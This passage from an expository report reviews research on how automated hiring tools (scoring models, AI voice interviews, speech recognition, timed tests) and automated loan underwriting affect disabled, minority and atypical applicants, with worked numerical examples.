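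The model must also be able to identify members of the group. Rambachan and Roth show that when it cannot, the effect can go in either direction. This is the usual case for disabled applicants, because employers' data seldom record disability. A long gap in employment may be a partial proxy for disability, but many people have gaps for other reasons, and many disabled people have none. A model that predicts managers' choices could learn to give lower scores to applicants with gaps, even without data on disability.

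Employers often use training methods that pass bias on. Rambachan and Roth note that hiring models commonly learn to predict the human decision. Pymetrics similarly trains its games on current staff, whom past managers chose.

### How inconsistent managers can help a model

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, reports that a hiring model chose more of the unusual candidates whom recruiters tended to reject, even though it should have inherited the recruiters' bias from its training data. A large company trained the model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs, counting an application as a success if the company had made an offer and as a failure if recruiters had rejected it.

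His explanation is that the recruiters were inconsistent. Suppose a recruiter repeatedly chooses between two applicants, one with the usual credentials and one with atypical credentials. The usual applicant would pass the interview 20% of the time and the atypical one 60%. The recruiter prefers the usual applicant but, because of mood, tiredness or chance, picks the atypical one in 30% of cases. Atypical applicants then get an offer in 18% of cases (0.3 × 0.6), and usual ones in 14% (0.7 × 0.2). A model trained on these records will rate atypical applicants higher and select them every time.

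If the recruiter had picked the atypical applicant in only 20% of cases, the figures would have been 12% and 16%. The model would then choose the usual applicant every time, and atypical applicants would lose the one-in-five chance they had with the recruiter. So the same method can remove a bias or make it total, depending on how often the recruiter picked atypical applicants.

The smaller the difference in quality, the more inconsistent recruiters' past choices must be for a model to correct their bias. In the example, the model favours atypical applicants if recruiters have chosen them more than 25% of the time. If atypical applicants passed 50% of the time and usual applicants 40%, that threshold would rise to 44%. Cowgill adds that a bias will not disappear completely unless the past choices were random. He also suggests that experts may produce worse training data than beginners because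 they are more consistent.

This is a problem for autistic applicants. If nearly all interviewers react badly to the same behaviour, there will be few successful hires who show it for a model to learn from. Cowgill says that some biases, perhaps those about race or gender, may be too consistent for a model to learn to correct. None of these studies measured how consistently managers reject disabled people.

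The company then let Cowgill test the model on real applicants. The model scored about 40,000 applications and estimated that roughly 800 applicants had at least a 10% chance of an offer. The company guaranteed interviews to a random half of them and let human recruiters decide whether to interview the rest. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

About half of the applicants the model selected would have got an interview from the recruiters anyway. The interview guarantee added another 30%, whom the recruiters would have rejected. These added applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both the model and the recruiters chose. They were also 18% more likely to accept, and once hired they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Cowgill measured productivity by the lines of code they added and deleted, which is crude, although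 colleagues had to review the code before the company accepted it.

Cowgill reports that the gains came mainly from people without a referral, a degree from an elite college or previous experience, and from people whose credentials were otherwise atypical. The model also selected more women and members of racial minorities. These results bear most directly on atypical people, but they are the least well supported in the study. Cowgill states them in the summary and introduction of the 2020 draft, but the sections that should contain the evidence are blank. The experiment provides no evidence about disability.

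The recruiters did not seem to spot decisive facts that the model missed. When Cowgill combined their ratings with the model's score, the ratings did not improve the prediction of who would pass the interviews. He found no group of candidates whom people judged better than the model did. However, the recruiters worked from the same résumés as the model, so they had little chance to learn anything it lacked. They also tended to defer to the model, agreeing with its choice in 85% of cases when they knew it, compared with 60% when they judged independently.

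Cowgill's results also show why inspecting a model's weights can be misleading. A model may subtract points for lack of experience and still help inexperienced applicants, if recruiters would have subtracted more. An auditor who found a negative weight on employment gaps would need to know how managers had treated gaps before deciding whether the model had made things worse.

### People whom no one has tried

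Cowgill's method relies on the accidental exceptions that managers made. Where they made none, the records contain no outcomes for a model to learn from. An employer that never interviews people with five-year employment gaps will not find out whether it should, and a model trained on its records cannot correct the practice if it is a mistake. If the employer follows the model, next year's records will lack those outcomes too.

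Researchers can learn how applicants fared after an employer rejected them by tracking whether they found work elsewhere. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment, tracked applicants' later employment and found that an AI assessment predicted it much better than human recruiters did. But later employment also depends on other employers' choices, so someone whom every employer marks down will look like a poor candidate.

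Li and colleagues tested deliberate exceptions using 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about one in ten of those it interviewed. Recruiters saw only what applicants entered online and never met them.

The researchers compared the recruiters with two models. Ordinary supervised learning, the usual method, estimates from past records how likely each applicant is to be hired if interviewed, and selects those with the highest estimates. The other model adds a bonus for being unlike the people in its records:

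score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

The unfamiliarity term measures how far an applicant's details are from the average in the training data. A difference counts for more if the data contain few examples of it. The multiplier, 1.96, comes from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, so the score is roughly the highest chance of being hired that is consistent with the data. This raises the scores of people the model has little data on, because they might turn out to be good.

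Suppose a model uses only one detail, whether the applicant has a long employment gap, and 100 of the 10,000 people in its records have one. It estimates that an applicant with a gap has an 8% chance of being hired and an applicant without one has a 20% chance. The formula adds an unfamiliarity bonus of about 0.195 for the applicant with the gap and 0.002 for the other. Their scores are 0.275 and 0.202, so the applicant with the gap gets the interview, whereas supervised learning would choose the other.

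The employer adds the result of each interview to the records and retrains the model. Suppose it interviews 400 more people with gaps and they do no better than expected. The bonus falls to about 0.086, the score for people with gaps falls to 0.166, and the model goes back to choosing people without gaps. If they do well, the estimate rises and they no longer need the bonus to be chosen. The employer pays for some unsuccessful interviews to learn whether its old estimate was right.

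Li and colleagues trained both models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then let them choose among those from January 2018 to April 2019. The models chose as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers updated them after every 100 applicants. The results for interview places and for the chance of being hired after an interview were:

| Who chose | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Hired if interviewed |
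|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13% of applicants. Both models chose people who were far more likely to be hired than those the recruiters chose, but supervised learning more than halved the Black and Hispanic share, while the exploration bonus more than doubled it. The share of chosen candidates who would have been hired was 32% with supervised learning and 27% with the exploration bonus, a small difference next to the gain over recruiters. Li and colleagues also tried supervised learning with a quota that matched interview places to the mix of applicants. Only about 10% of those chosen would have been hired, partly because the model had to choose a set number from each group whether or not strong candidates had applied that month.

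The bonus also shifted interviews between groups. The Asian share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43%, while the white share stayed at about a third. Most applicants were Asian, so being Asian was familiar and earned little bonus. An employer that tracked results only for Black and Hispanic applicants would miss this loss.

The results for supervised learning seem to contradict Rambachan and Roth. Li and colleagues trained a model only on people the company had interviewed, which can reverse bias, yet it chose fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did. The likely reason is that the recruiters had no useful knowledge beyond the data. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others, but the applicants the strict ones chose were no more likely to be hired than those the lenient ones chose. So recruiters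 had probably not selected Black and Hispanic applicants for strengths missing from the data. Such selection would have made the model favour those groups.

The same check makes the hiring figures more believable. The company never interviewed most of the people the models chose, so Li and colleagues estimated their chances from similar applicants whom it did interview. Those estimates would be too high if recruiters had been screening out people with faults that the records missed, but the check suggests recruiters were not doing this. The figures are still estimates from old records, and no employer in the study used the models on live applicants. The researchers could also update the models only with people the company had interviewed, and over the 16 months they saw no sign that either model was learning.

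Whether an applicant is hired also depends on the company's own judgment of quality. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a few hundred workers, and these gave no sign that the people the models chose would do worse in the job. For an autistic applicant, the reliance on the company's judgment is the method's weakest point. A bonus could get him an interview, but if the interviewers mark him down for looking at the table, the model will record a failure. After enough such failures, the model has more evidence against people like him, so the bonus shrinks and the model stops choosing them.

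The bonus also goes only to people whose data are unusual, such as someone with an unusual career. A dyslexic person with an ordinary résumé would not get it, and might not need it at this stage.

### When hiding information hurts

If managers or models penalize a group, an obvious remedy is to hide who belongs to it. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) tested this in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The French public employment service offered to remove names and other identifying details from the résumés it sent to employers. Among employers who agreed to take part, it chose at random which would get anonymous résumés and sent the others ordinary ones.

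Employers who received anonymous résumés were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates, mainly people from immigrant families or poor neighbourhoods. The researchers give two explanations. Employers who volunteered were probably more welcoming to minorities than most, so anonymity had less bias to remove. And employers who could see that a candidate belonged to a minority seemed to make allowances for weaknesses in the résumé, such as a gap in employment, which employers with anonymous résumés did not make.

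Other evidence fits the second explanation. When Li and colleagues hid race, ethnicity and gender from the model with the exploration bonus, the Black and Hispanic share of the applicants it selected fell from 24% to 14%, still above the share among recruiters' picks. The Asian share rose to 63%, because Asian applicants' less common education and work histories now made them look unfamiliar. Autor and Scarborough cite Holzer, Raphael and Stoll, who found that employers who checked criminal records were more likely to hire minority workers. Holzer and colleagues concluded that employers who did not check were guessing at criminal history from race.

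The French result does not show that hiding a disability would hurt disabled applicants, and the correspondence experiments suggest that it would help them. Ameri and colleagues' fictional candidates got fewer replies when their cover letters mentioned a disability. Leaving it out would have helped, because the rest of the application showed no weakness that a disability could explain.

Real applicants often have something to explain, such as five years out of work because of an illness. Mentioning the illness may get them fewer replies, but an employer who sees only the gap may assume something worse. Hiding only the illness could therefore hurt their chances more than hiding both or showing both. Employers face the same choice when they decide which data to give a model. If the data include gaps but not illness, the model can only treat everyone with a gap according to how people with gaps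 have usually turned out.

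## How automated tests and interviews score unusual behaviour

When an employer automates an interview, software can collect the evidence by asking questions and recording the answers, judge it by turning the answers into a score, or do both. A voice program may question applicants while a recruiter marks the recordings, or a recruiter may hold the interview while a model marks the transcript. An applicant with unusual speech or behaviour can lose points at both stages, but for different reasons that call for different remedies.

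### From speech to score

Avery, Ip, Leibbrandt and Vecci describe a widely used scoring system in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. Their experiment ran on a commercial platform that had hosted more than 70 million interviews. The applicant sits alone and records answers to five set questions, with a minute to practise each one and up to two minutes to answer. The software then scores the recording in three steps:

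1. Speech recognition turns the recording into text. The later steps use only this text, so the applicant's face and tone of voice do not affect the score.
2. A language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content. A simpler program notes which words the answer contains and ignores their order.
3. A statistical model turns all this into marks for communication and for one other quality, such as adaptability or composure. The final score, from 0 to 5, is the average of the marks.

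The vendor trained the last model on more than 125,000 interviews, each marked by two or three experts. The model therefore predicts the experts' marks rather than job performance. If the experts tended to mark down answers that were blunt or wandered into detail, the model will probably do the same.

This system has one clear advantage over the manager for the autistic analyst, because it has no record of where he looks. The questions may also suit him, because each asks for a particular occasion, then for the situation, what the applicant did and the result. Similar wording narrowed the gap for autistic candidates in the study by Maras and colleagues. But the platform asks for everything at once, and no interviewer is there to ask for more detail. Twenty-five people who finished the interview got no AI score because their answers were too short. The same could happen to an autistic applicant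 who answers a question literally and then stops.

Deaf applicants and people who stutter are more likely to lose points at the first step, transcription. Researchers measure transcription by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The best systems have error rates of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026). In *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a project on speech recognition for people who stutter, a small model called Whisper-base had an error rate of 21.5%, which further training cut to 18.3%. Some of the gap may come from the small model rather than the stuttering, since the two works did not test the same systems on the same recordings. But *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) reports that current systems fail more often as stuttering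 gets more severe.

Speech recognition also consistently does worse on deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, according to *EvolveCaptions* (2025). The paper attributes this mainly to training on fluent, non-disabled speech, which differs from many deaf people's speech in rhythm and articulation. The errors can include phrases the speaker never said.

In a 200-word answer, an error rate of 21.5% means about 43 transcription errors, compared with 10 to 24 for the best systems on ordinary conversation. Many of these would be harmless, since a model can usually recover the meaning of a sentence that lacks a "the", but others would lower the applicant's score. The vendor's scoring gives credit for the word "team" when it rates teamwork, so an applicant loses that credit if the transcript records "team" as "theme". A recruiter who reads only the transcript might not notice the mistake either.

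For people who stutter, it is not obvious what a correct transcript is. *What Counts as an Error?* gives the example of a two-second recording that one system transcribes as "and I got it" and another as "and i got i i got it". If the correct transcript is what the speaker meant to say, the second system has added three words to a four-word sentence, an error rate of 75%. If it is every sound the speaker made, and the longer version is accurate, the first system has dropped three of seven words, an error rate of 43%. Researchers mostly use the intended words. This is also the fairer choice for hiring, unless the job requires fluent speech, because a literal transcript passes the stutter on to a model that scores communication.

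Speech recognition software doesn't reliably transcribe repeated and broken-off words. *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features* (2026) found that one system transcribed them with only 30% to 56% accuracy. The study tested thirteen speakers and doesn't describe them as people who stutter. Those who hesitated most did not always have the most errors, so it would be hard to predict from an applicant's speech how accurate the transcript will be.

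### When software asks the questions

Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report the largest experiment on automated interviews in *Voice AI in Firms*. They randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision, so the two groups differed only in who interviewed them. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer. They were also more likely to start the job and stay in it, and those hired were no less productive.

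According to an earlier draft, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), the jobs were in the Philippines, and the AI, called Anna, told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the hiring decision. Recruiters made offers to 9.73% of the applicants Anna interviewed and 8.70% of those interviewed by recruiters. Anna and the recruiters used the same guide of up to 14 topics, but Anna covered ten or more in half its interviews, while recruiters did so in only a quarter of theirs. Recruiters also ended interviews early much more often, after deciding that the applicant did not meet a requirement.

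Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. Recruiters each run interviews in their own way, which adds noise to the evidence, and the AI reduces that noise. This could help an atypical applicant whom a recruiter might have cut off after a slow start. It would not remove a penalty for a flat voice, for example, because the same recruiters still judged the recordings and may dislike the voice there too. Applicants who came to a recruitment site had one further protection with Anna, because they spoke to it by phone and no one watched them answer.

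The experiment provides no evidence on whether disabled applicants shared in the gains. The researchers' statistical controls include gender but not disability. In a survey, they asked applicants whether they felt discriminated against because of gender, but did not ask about disability. About 3% reported gender discrimination after an AI interview and 6% after a human one.

Some of the results suggest ways disabled applicants could lose out. Anna replied, on average, between 0.4 and 1.8 seconds after an applicant spoke. A person who stutters can fall silent for longer than that in the middle of a word, and the program could treat the silence as the end of the answer. Anna also invited applicants to ask for clarification, but in the interviews that recruiters conducted, applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer. A hard-of-hearing applicant who asks the interviewer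 to repeat things would be asking more questions for a reason unrelated to the job.

Recruiters also gave the interview less weight when the AI had conducted it. Every applicant took a standardized test of language and analytical skills, and the researchers estimated how much each result affected the chance of an offer among applicants who came in person. The figures below are in percentage points for each standard deviation of improvement:

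| Who interviewed | Effect of interview score | Effect of language test score |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 10.0 | 11.5 |
| AI voice agent | 7.1 | 13.7 |

A dyslexic applicant might interview one standard deviation better than average but score one standard deviation worse on the language test, which involves reading passages and spotting errors. The applicant's chance of an offer would be 1.5 percentage points below average after a human interview and 6.6 points below after an AI interview. This is because the interview counted for less and the language test for more when AI did the interviewing. The lower weight on the interview is the firmer finding. The extra weight on the language test was only marginally significant, and not significant when the researchers added applicants who had applied remotely. Still, automating one part of hiring can change how much another part counts,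 and an audit of the interview alone would miss this.

The AI and human interviewers both asked applicants about gaps in their employment, so people who had been ill for years still had to explain the gap. Applicants who accepted an offer could also face medical checks before starting, so a disabled applicant who did well with Anna might still lose the job.

### Letting applicants choose

Perhaps disabled applicants could choose whichever interviewer suits them, AI or human. In the same experiment, Jabarian and Henkel let a third group of applicants choose, and 78% chose the AI. These applicants scored lower on the standardized test than those who chose a human, averaging 3.14 out of 6 on the language part compared with 3.37.

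Because of that difference, employers can learn something about applicants' ability from which interviewer they choose. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarizes follow-up work by Jabarian and Reshidi, who used the data to model how employers' use of that choice affects employers and applicants. If employers ignore it, applicants gain and employers lose, because more weak applicants get hired. If employers use it and applicants don't know, employers choose more accurately, but less able applicants lose out. If applicants do know, employers and able applicants gain slightly, and less able applicants are still worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

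These results come from a model and concern ability, not disability. The model leaves out reasons disabled people may have for choosing a human or AI interviewer. An autistic applicant may choose the AI because it is predictable and he doesn't have to manage eye contact. An employer that has learned to associate this choice with lower test scores would mark him down for it. A deaf applicant whose speech the software transcribes badly has reason to choose a human, and the same employer would count that choice in her favour. The employer could protect both applicants by offering the choice but hiding it from the people who decide.

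### Who drops out of recorded interviews

Anna holds a conversation with applicants, but many employers use one-way interviews, in which applicants record their answers with no one on the other end. Avery and colleagues advertised three technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. In the comparison group, applicants only had to click a link to say they were still interested, and 85% did. Of those invited to a live online interview, 68% took part, while 40% of those asked to record a one-way interview completed it. One-way interviews made applicants about 53% less likely to continue than the comparison group.

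Strong applicants dropped out too. Among those with a college degree, 87% of the comparison group continued, but 41% of those asked to record an interview did. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete an interview, and applicants were 6 points less likely to complete a video interview than an audio one. Telling applicants that an AI, not a human, would judge them made little difference.

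To find out why people left, the researchers showed 606 people with relevant skills a hypothetical invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. Those invited to a recorded interview rated its fairness 6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for the live one. They also thought the employer had invited more applicants, so they expected more competition. People who thought the interview less fair or expected more competition said they were less likely to complete it.

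The experiment recorded applicants' gender, race, education and experience, but it has no reported results on disability. A recorded interview could make disabled applicants more or less likely to finish applying. Someone who expects the software to misunderstand her speech has an extra reason to give up, while someone who finds live interviews exhausting may prefer a recording he can make at home. An employer would need to know which effect is larger, because the impact ratio is usually calculated only among people who finish, so it can miss those who give up. Suppose 100 disabled and 100 non-disabled people apply, 30 and 45 of them complete the recording, and the AI passes half of those who finish in each group. The impact ratio is 1 among those who finished, but among all applicants it is 15% divided by 22.5%, or 0.67, which is below the 0.8 that draws scrutiny.

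### When software marks the answers

Avery and colleagues then tested the second job, judging. For 1,019 applicants who completed a recorded interview, they compared the platform's AI score with a score from professional recruiters using the same criteria. The AI gave higher scores than the recruiters did to women and underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, and lower scores to men and to white and Asian applicants. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on shortlists based on the AI's scores than on the recruiters' shortlists, and the share of underrepresented minorities was over 7 points higher.

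Whether using the AI reduced bias or moved it depends on whether its scores or the recruiters' were more accurate. Men made up 59% of those who completed the interview but 42% of the AI's top tenth, so they were about half as likely as women to reach it (an impact ratio of about 0.51). Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top tenth, which gives women a ratio of about 0.84. By the usual threshold of 0.8, only the AI's shortlist would draw scrutiny.

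The best evidence for the AI comes from applicants' later careers. The researchers found about 80% of the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' score. The AI's score also predicted moves from unemployment into work, while the recruiters' score did not. Both were weak predictors, however. The AI's score explained about 2% of the variation in who got a new job, and the recruiters' score less than 1%. The AI predicted about equally well for men and women, although this does not show that the gap between their average scores was right.

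The recruiters watched or listened to the recordings, while the AI worked from transcripts. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of replacing the judge from the effect of hiding applicants' faces and voices. Whelpley and May found that people judged autistic candidates much more favourably from transcripts than from video, so hiding these cues might account for much of any gain for autistic applicants. If it did, an employer could get that benefit by giving its recruiters accurate transcripts.

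The recruiters' marks for the later questions correlated above 0.8 with their mark for the first, whereas the AI's correlated at about 0.5. Avery and colleagues take this as a sign that the recruiters formed an impression early and kept it. An applicant who stutters most at the beginning, when nerves are worst, would benefit from a judge who marks each answer separately. But the AI also marked communication on every question, so an applicant with a habit of speech that it scores badly would lose points five times. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, warns that automated interviews can reward a style of communication unrelated to job performance.

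Some employers use AI both to ask interview questions and to rate the answers. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior developer post to either ordinary résumé screening or an interview in which an AI asked the questions and rated each skill. Recruiters used the results to choose 35 people from each group for a final interview, and the final interviewers did not know which group anyone came from. Of those chosen with the AI's help, 54% passed, compared with 34% of the others. With so few finalists, this difference could be due to chance. The AI route favoured younger applicants with less experience and fewer advanced degrees, which could help people with little on their résumés. But only 24% of those invited completed the AI interview, and successful applicants still had to pass a final interview with a human.

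### When a test measures the impairment

Tests with no interviewer can also mark disabled people down. A test is valid if its scores predict how well people do the job, but a test that is valid for most applicants can measure something other than ability to do the job for a few, such as the applicant in Trewin's example who is slowed down by a screen reader. A time limit can have this effect even when no applicant needs special software to use the test.

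Suppose an employer tests reasoning with 40 written questions in 20 minutes and passes anyone who scores 30 or more. Most applicants need 10 seconds to read a question and 15 seconds to solve it, so they finish with time to spare. A dyslexic applicant solves the questions just as fast but needs 25 seconds to read each one:

| Applicant | Time per question | Questions reached | Share answered correctly | Score |
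|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reasoner | 25 seconds | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Weaker reasoner | 25 seconds | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| Strong reasoner with dyslexia | 40 seconds | 30 | 90% | 27 |

The dyslexic applicant answers more accurately than the weaker reasoner, but she fails and the weaker reasoner passes. The other two applicants reach every question, so their scores depend only on reasoning, while hers also depends on reading speed. If few applicants read this slowly, the problem will not show in the test's overall accuracy.

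She needs 26 minutes and 40 seconds to reach every question, and would then score 36. The employer could give extra time only to people who ask for it, which US law often requires as an accommodation, but those applicants would have to disclose a disability first. It could instead give everyone 27 minutes. In this example, the other applicants' scores wouldn't change, because they all finish in under 17 minutes. If many non-disabled applicants also ran out of time, a longer limit would change their scores too, and the employer would have to decide whether speed matters in the job. It might for someone who answers customers by live chat, but it probably doesn't for the data analyst, who can take an extra 15 seconds to read a question without anyone noticing.

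Personality tests raise a similar problem. They ask applicants to describe themselves and score the answers on traits such as positivity, emotional awareness and liveliness. Depression may lower someone's positivity score, and an autistic person may score low on liveliness because of how he usually behaves with others. If the job doesn't need these traits, the test is measuring the condition. *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit, makes this argument. It also cites research showing that psychologists had substantially overestimated for decades how well cognitive tests predict job performance, which weakens the argument that a test's accuracy justifies marking some applicants down unfairly.

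Luria and colleagues also asked disabled people to take a personality test, cognitive tests and an AI-scored video interview, then describe the experience. The participants included autistic and deaf people, and people with low vision, brain injuries, intellectual disabilities or limited mobility. Some did or wanted hourly work, and others were lawyers or law students. Most thought the tests discriminated against them and measured job-relevant skills poorly. One said it "felt like it was a test of, 'how disabled are you?'" Some thought that interviewing remotely, in their own time, could be useful if humans supervised it, but most doubted that changes could remove the bias.

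The study is good evidence of the barriers that disabled people meet in such tests. It is weaker evidence of how many qualified people the tests reject, because it relied on participants' accounts and did not compare their scores with their work.

Two complaints by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, concern the same questions. In May 2024 it asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consulting firm that sells hiring tests. It alleged that Aon marketed its tests as free of bias, although its personality test asks about traits closely linked to autism and to mental health conditions. Aon replied that its tests follow industry practice and the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. That reply does little to address the point about autism, because a test can meet those guidelines without anyone checking how autistic people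 score.

In March 2025 the ACLU's Colorado branch and its partners filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which sells video interview software. They acted for a deaf Indigenous woman who worked for Intuit and had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused her request for human captioning, had her take an automated video interview, and later rejected her with advice to practise "active listening". Intuit denied the allegations and said it accommodates applicants. HireVue said Intuit had not used its AI scoring in the interview.

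HireVue's reply concerns only who judged her answers. If she had to follow spoken questions without the captions she requested, her answers may have been worse as a result, and a human recruiter would have marked them down just as a model would.

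## What changed when lenders automated the loan decision

A lender's decisions are easier to check than an employer's, because a borrower either repays or doesn't. An employer usually has only supervisors' ratings or length of stay, and both can be unfair to a disabled worker. Many lenders also automated at different times or to different degrees, which lets researchers compare them. The resulting studies measure race and gender but not disability.

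### Which steps the software takes over

In the 1950s and 1960s, American loan officers largely decided for themselves whether an applicant was creditworthy. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022), numerical methods for estimating risk existed, but lenders did not use them widely. Witnesses later told Congress about practices such as making a single woman find a man to co-sign her mortgage.

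*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) describes how a US mortgage application works now. A loan officer or a website checks the applicant's credit score and stated income, suggests a type of loan, and may advise weak applicants not to continue. Those who continue submit payslips, tax returns and bank statements. The lender enters the details into an automated underwriting system, a program that estimates the risk of default and recommends whether to approve the loan. An underwriter in a separate department then makes the final decision.

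The most common program comes from Fannie Mae, a mortgage company under government management. The program's inputs include late payments, the length of the credit history, existing debts, savings and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. It cannot use race, gender or neighbourhood.

| Step | Loan officer in the 1960s | Typical US mortgage now | Online personal loan |
|---|---|---|---|
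| Takes the application | Loan officer | Loan officer or website | Website |
| Estimates the risk | Loan officer | Software | Software |
| Decides | Loan officer | Underwriter | Software |

The last column describes the platform that Coots and colleagues audited, where no human takes part in approving or pricing a loan.

The arrangement in the middle column already removes much of what could hurt an autistic applicant, because the underwriter works from a file and doesn't see whether he makes eye contact. A lender could get that benefit without software by dividing the work between two people. Underwriters can also depart from the software's recommendation. They may reject a loan it approved because they can't verify the applicant's income, or approve one it didn't because the applicant has a good explanation for a blemish in the credit history. Someone who missed payments while in hospital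 needs an underwriter who will make that exception, just as Meehl's professor with the broken leg needs someone to overrule the formula.

### Loans that carried no risk for the lender

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) makes it possible to study the effect of automating the paperwork alone. Through this pandemic programme, the US government lent small businesses about $800 billion via private lenders. Every business could borrow two and a half times its monthly payroll, and the government guaranteed the whole loan. Lenders had no default risk to estimate and no interest rate to set. But some received 100 or 1,000 times their usual number of applications, so they had to choose whose to process first.

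Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, estimated the race of business owners from their names and locations for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned businesses received 26.5% of the loans made by fintech lenders, the online firms that automate most, but 6.2% of loans from the four largest banks and 3.3% from small banks, which automate least. Across all lenders, Black-owned businesses received 8.6% of the loans, according to NBER's *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), a summary of an earlier draft.

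Because fintech lenders differ from small banks in many ways besides automation, Howell and colleagues also looked at smaller banks that handed their PPP paperwork to an outside software provider partway through the programme. Before the change, 4.4% of these banks' loans went to Black-owned businesses. Afterwards, the share rose by 6 percentage points more than at comparable banks that did not automate. The banks chose to automate, so something else may have changed at the same time, but this is better evidence than comparing different kinds of lender.

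Automation could have this effect in three ways, the first of which is by making loans cheaper to process. Lenders earned a fee of 5% on loans of up to $350,000, so the median fintech loan of $15,338 brought in about $770. A bank would lose money on that loan if an employee's time on the application cost $900, but could profit if software did the same work for $100. Black-owned businesses tended to need smaller loans, so cheaper processing helped them more.

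Automated lenders also served a wider area. A bank mostly serves the areas around its branches, while an online lender can serve businesses in areas with few banks, and those businesses are more likely to be Black-owned.

Finally, automation left less room for human bias, for example in deciding whose application to process first. Howell and colleagues looked for this by accounting for loan size, location, industry and other business characteristics. Black-owned businesses were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech lender, and accounting for these characteristics reduced the gap to 12.1 points. At the banks that automated, it reduced the effect of automation only from 6 points to 4.3.

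The remaining gap could reflect bias or something the researchers could not see. Two further results point to bias. First, automating had a larger effect in places with more racial hostility, which the researchers measured in six ways, including racist Google searches and survey answers. The second result comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that sent about 280,000 completed applications to different lenders almost at random. Fintech lenders showed no racial gap in approvals, but conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points, or 12.3%, less likely to lend to Black-owned businesses than to similar ones. That is an impact ratio of about 0.88, too high to draw scrutiny under the employment guidelines. The gap still left some businesses without loans, since Black-owned businesses whose applications went to conventional lenders were also 5.8 points more likely to get no PPP loan from any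 lender.

One of the researchers worked for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data. The main results do not depend on Ocrolus's records, which the researchers used to check whether the racial gap arose because banks favoured existing customers. Banks did favour them, but this did not explain the gap.

The PPP results are the clearest case of automation reducing bias, but the decision was unusual because the software did not have to predict risk. It therefore could not learn past prejudice from loan records or misjudge a group's chances of repaying.

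### Letting software approve risky borrowers

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) insures mortgages for people with low credit scores or small down payments. Its software, the TOTAL Scorecard, predicts risk from over a hundred pieces of data and returns either "Accept" or "Refer", which sends the application to a human underwriter. From 2013, the software automatically referred anyone with a credit score below 620 whose monthly debt payments exceeded 43% of income. In August 2016, the FHA changed this rule so that the software could accept those borrowers too.

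Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024), in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets*, found that the share of low-score borrowers' mortgages above the 43% line rose immediately, from 8–9% to nearly 37% within five months. Many of these borrowers would otherwise have got a smaller loan that kept them under the line, so the total number of loans rose by much less. In a later version of the paper, Gao and colleagues put that increase at 10.3%, using borrowers the rule never affected to estimate what would have happened without the change.

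Borrowers with similar scores and debts were no more likely to fall behind than before, even in areas where unemployment rose most. The pool as a whole became somewhat riskier because it included more people with high debts. Gao and colleagues estimate that the FHA could cover the cost by raising its annual insurance premium by 0.0182 percentage points, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan. Lower-risk borrowers would pay part of that.

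Human reviewers could gather more information than the software. They could build a credit history for someone without a score and ask how the applicant planned to repay, and a review could take several weeks. Yet for most borrowers the extra information did not make the loans noticeably safer. Gao and colleagues suggest that the figures in the file already reflected most of the risk, and that lenders were also being cautious to protect themselves. If a lender's own underwriter approved a loan that went bad, the FHA might find a mistake and hold the lender liable. Approval by the FHA's own program reduced that worry. Consistent with this, lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16% at banks but only 11% at other mortgage lenders, which tend to tolerate more risk.

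They also tested whether lending grew only because the software relieved overworked staff. Lending grew more in markets where lenders were less busy, the opposite of what that explanation predicts. New lenders also explain little of the growth, since existing ones made 81% of the high-debt loans after the change.

But the gains were uneven. Loans to high-income borrowers rose by 14% and loans to low-income borrowers by 4%. Loans to white borrowers rose by 11% and loans to Black borrowers by 1%, so lending to Black borrowers fell relative to lending to white borrowers, although neither group lost loans. Using a model that separates lenders' decisions from borrowers' demand, Gao and colleagues estimate that lenders' approvals account for only about a third of the racial difference. Most of it came from demand, perhaps because Black borrowers had less cash for a purchase or did not know that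 the rule had changed.

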